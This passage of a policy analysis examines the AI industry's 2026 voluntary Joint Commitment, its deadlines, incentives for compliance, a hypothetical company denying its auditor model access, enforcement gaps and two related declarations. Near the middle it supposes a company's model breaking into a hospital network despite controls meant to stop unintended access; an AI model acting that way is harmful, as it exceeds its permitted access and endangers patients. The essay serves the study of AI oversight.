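On 3 December, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The table lists the deadlines the White House announced afterwards, using the verbs in its statement as reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | Step | Verb | What an outsider could check |
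|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed" | Whether the company names a team, but not how much power the team has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for putting the internal controls in place | "agreed" | The whole step, since an announcement is public |
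| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim" | Almost nothing, since a company that tried and failed has still aimed |

The companies promise the first four steps but only "aim" to carry out the board review. This is the weakest verb, yet the review is one of the most important steps, because the board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes the problems everyone else finds. The strongest verb, "committed", applies to standards that each company apparently writes for itself, so a company could meet the deadline for them by setting a very low minimum.

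The dates are still an improvement. In September, a company that had not hired an auditor could say it was looking for one. From January, outsiders can ask for the auditor's name and treat silence as a bad sign.

LaCasse and Stan may disagree about how serious it is to miss a deadline. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) describes the pledges as still voluntary and says the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

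### Whether keeping the promise pays

Much of the Joint Commitment is easy to keep. AP notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* claims that every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. Companies have little reason to abandon what they would do anyway, so these parts should hold, but they also change little. The commitment is harder to keep when an auditor finds a fault and the company has to delay a release to fix it.

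We can adapt the earlier worked example to show the difference. Suppose a developer earns 3 per period while it keeps its promise. Breaking the promise saves it g in every period, but once outsiders find out, it loses L in every later period because they trust it less. With a discount factor d and a detection lag of k periods, the developer gains by keeping its word if

L × d^k ≥ g.

With the same patience as before and a lag of two periods, d^k is 0.58. If a breach saves only the auditor's fee, say 0.1, a loss of trust worth 0.17 per period is enough to deter it. If the breach saves 1 by avoiding a delay, the loss has to be about 1.7, more than half of what the developer earns.

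Trust may be worth that much to some companies. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and used to work on AI policy at Google, thinks the companies' biggest incentive is that they want people to use their products. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he adds that many people inside the companies are sincerely worried about the risks. The companies do have distrust to overcome. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* cites a September survey in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

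But customers may not be able to tell which of the six companies keep their commitments. If they can't, they will trust or distrust all six together, and a careless company will still share the benefit, as the worst polluters did under Responsible Care.

### An auditor without access

Suppose one of the six companies hires an auditor on 20 December, well before the deadline. In February, the auditor asks to examine a model the company is still training. The company refuses because it is worried about leaks, and provides summaries of its own tests instead. The auditor writes a report based on the summaries, and the company releases the model in March.

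The company has met the December deadline. It could argue that it has also kept its September promise, because it found an auditor, the auditor assessed its controls, and it never promised access to models. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists other things the signatories left open, including the auditor's qualifications, the standard of independence, the testing methods and the publication of results.

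A critic could reply that the auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, and that the first layer describes controls that operate during training. An auditor who learns about training only from the company's own summaries has not assessed those controls independently. The critic's reading seems better, but the company could answer that it would have shown the auditor its monitoring records, and that assessing controls doesn't require access to the model itself. The auditor also has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", a standard that the company sets.

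The other signatories might disagree about this case because their own practices differ. Anthropic has given METR broad access to its internal systems, while OpenAI's assessors work under narrower terms. A company that restricts its own auditor has an interest in treating the refusal as normal.

Even well-informed readers have differed on what the page promises. Mehta said it included an independent evaluator inside each company. Sanger wrote that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts with the power to blow the whistle. But in the text that ANI quotes, the companies promise only to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator. Amodei and Altman had promised embedded evaluators earlier in September, so Mehta and Sanger may have combined the two pledges. A customer who shared their reading would see the refusal as a clear breach, while one who relied on the page alone might not.

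### Rules with principles inside them

Most duties in the Joint Commitment look like rules but depend on a word that works like a principle. Anyone can check whether a company has an auditor, but people can disagree about whether an auditor is "independent" if the company pays it or buys other services from it. Similarly, a company can show that it has internal controls without showing that they are "robust". The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky points out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the signatories did not define robust internal controls or "alignment", or propose a way to measure either.

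The duty to create a board committee is clearer, because a company can publish the names of the committee's members. But as the National Law Review notes, the signatories did not agree on what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If the auditor in our example complained, the committee could read the complaint, accept management's explanation and still have done its job.

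The companies promised controls meant to prevent their models from hacking or gaining access to technical systems "in unintended ways". Outsiders can often recognise a break-in when it comes to light, but a break-in would not prove that a company had broken its promise. If a company's model broke into a hospital's network, the company could say that it had such controls and that they had failed. The break-in would still be strong evidence that the controls were poor.

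The signatories could settle the example with one extra rule, such as requiring each company either to give its auditor access to every model it had trained for more than 30 days or to publish its refusal and reasons within a week. Companies could still protect secrets, but the public would know when they had refused access.

### Who would see the refusal and who would punish it

The auditor would know about the refusal immediately, and the internal team probably would too. The board committee should learn of it from their reports. Customers and the public might never hear of it, because the companies did not promise to publish audit reports and the auditor's contract might forbid discussing the refusal.

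If the refusal stayed hidden for five periods instead of two, the loss of trust would have to be about 3.9 per period to outweigh a gain of 1. That is more than the developer earns. David Robinson, who recently left a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, says in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". A company could therefore release several more models before anyone outside learned that the auditor had not seen the first.

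Suppose the auditor resigns in April and publicly explains why. In the earlier example, a business customer left only if it thought the others were more than two-thirds likely to leave too. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the others would leave over a breach they recognised, the customer would leave only if it thought they were at least 74 per cent likely to recognise this one. The likelihood seems lower than that when the company has a respectable argument that it kept its promise.

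The other signatories could raise the matter at one of their regular meetings. But they have no procedure for complaints and no agreed penalty, and each may not want to invite questions about its own auditor. Nvidia sells chips to other AI developers and could in theory sell fewer to the offender, but it would lose revenue. A joint decision to cut off a competitor would also carry a serious antitrust risk.

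This leaves the government, whose task force could ask the company for an explanation but has announced no penalty if the company doesn't give one. Congressman Ro Khanna has proposed that auditors report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Under his proposal, the agency in our example would have learned of the refusal in February, while the company could still change its mind before releasing the model.

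The government also has powers that the Joint Commitment does not mention. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly supports the document, asks whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government could in effect ban a company's models through export controls, as it did with Anthropic's. It worries that the executive branch could impose sanctions with little justification.

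This discretion could also weaken deterrence, as wrongful public condemnation can. A company has less reason to keep its promise if it expects the government to penalise it even when it complies.

### What law applies

Mehta regards the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices as the main way to enforce the Joint Commitment. In our example, the commission would have a stronger case if the company had advertised that an independent auditor had checked the new model than if it had said only that it had an auditor, which was true.

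It is unclear whether the commission would act. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the commission. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so he knows what the companies agreed to, but he may be reluctant to sue over a programme he helps to run.

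David Sacks argues that existing security laws would punish companies that neglected such problems. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage has happened. In our example nobody has yet been harmed, so they would probably not help.

### How the text changes

The signatories did not agree on a procedure for amending the Joint Commitment or leaving it. So far they have changed it by adding to it, but the December deadlines appeared in a White House post on X, not in a document the companies signed. A company that missed a deadline could say that the White House had overstated what the company had agreed to. Each company could remove this excuse by publishing the five steps in its own words.

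The companies could add detail to the commitment at their regular meetings, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might eventually do some of this. If the companies agreed that auditors must have access to models in training, the February refusal would become a clear breach. They could also agree that auditors need no such access, and customers would have no say.

A new government might lose interest. Sanger compares the document with the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, which were more detailed. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, recalls that the administration knew pledges alone would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office.

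The Cato Institute also sees no obvious consequence for a new frontier developer that has not signed and ignores the four layers. Courts might eventually treat the layers as the industry's standard of care, but this would require litigation, and the legal position would be unclear until then. Smaller companies had no say in rules that may one day apply to them. AI Central sees that prospect as the main attraction for the six signatories, since turning the four layers into law would make smaller competitors bear costs that the signatories have already paid.

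### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg called the Joint Commitment "a start" and an accord that the whole industry could come to. The Cato Institute praises it for letting companies choose their own auditors without a government licence, and for looking for flaws before they cause harm. It also expects audits to help courts distinguish a reckless company from one that followed the best practice of the time but had an accident. The National Law Review suggests that duties to have controls and test them may age better than detailed technical rules, because the technology changes quickly.

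These are good arguments for the four-layer structure, but most of them depend on auditors having access to the information they need. If the company in our example later caused an accident, its audit report would mostly repeat the company's own account, so it would be little help to a court and could even make a reckless company look careful.

Many critics object that the companies remain in charge of their own oversight. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) says they can define its scope and scale. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the document "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no stated consequences for a breach. The psychologist Gary Marcus noted that the document did not mention slowing down, although several signatories had supported the idea two weeks earlier.

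Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, takes the strongest position, arguing that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. The early record of Responsible Care supports his argument, as does the nuclear operators' reliance on a regulator that could close a plant.

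But "only" is probably too strong. Liability usually comes after the harm, and a court needs a standard for judging whether a developer was careless. Regulators need auditors who know how to examine a frontier model. A working system of audits could supply both the standard and the auditors, even if companies set it up voluntarily. The Joint Commitment could therefore make later regulation easier, but it could also delay regulation if politicians treat it as a reason not to act. Trump's remarks about self-policing suggest this is a real danger.

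### The Paris declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

AI developers signed two more statements within ten weeks of the lunch. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text of the first, which nine companies and the leaders of nine countries signed on 9 November. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. Microsoft signed, although it had not done so at the White House.

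The Paris declaration goes further than the Joint Commitment. Developers commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to having a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promise confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. An employee who knew about the refused auditor could use such a channel, but the declaration creates none in the United States, which did not sign it.

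The drafters, however, added several qualifications to the commitment on outside evaluation. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with their "existing practices and arrangements". A company that had always kept auditors away from unfinished models could call that an existing practice.

The Dumfries House Principles are the broadest of the three texts. King Charles III hosted a meeting on AI at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and on 4 December the companies launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences. The principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. According to The National, they also say that developers and the companies that deploy their models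 should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Sharing responsibility in this way could matter after an accident, but the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, and LaCasse finds it unclear whether they bind anyone.

| | Joint Commitment | Paris declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
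| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
| Government role | The US president signed | Nine national leaders signed | The King hosted the launch |
| Outside checks | An auditor assesses each company's controls | Independent evaluators examine models, where appropriate | A general promise of transparency |
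| Publishing results | No promise | Non-sensitive findings, in a standard format | A general promise of transparency |
| Deadlines | Five, which the White House announced in December | None | None reported |
| Is refusing the auditor a breach? | Arguably | Probably not, if the company has always refused | It depends on what "transparent" means |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts. If either company refused its auditor, critics could accuse it of breaking the text that seemed strictest, and it could defend itself by citing the one that seemed most lenient. The two companies could prevent this by stating that they will follow the most demanding text wherever the texts overlap.
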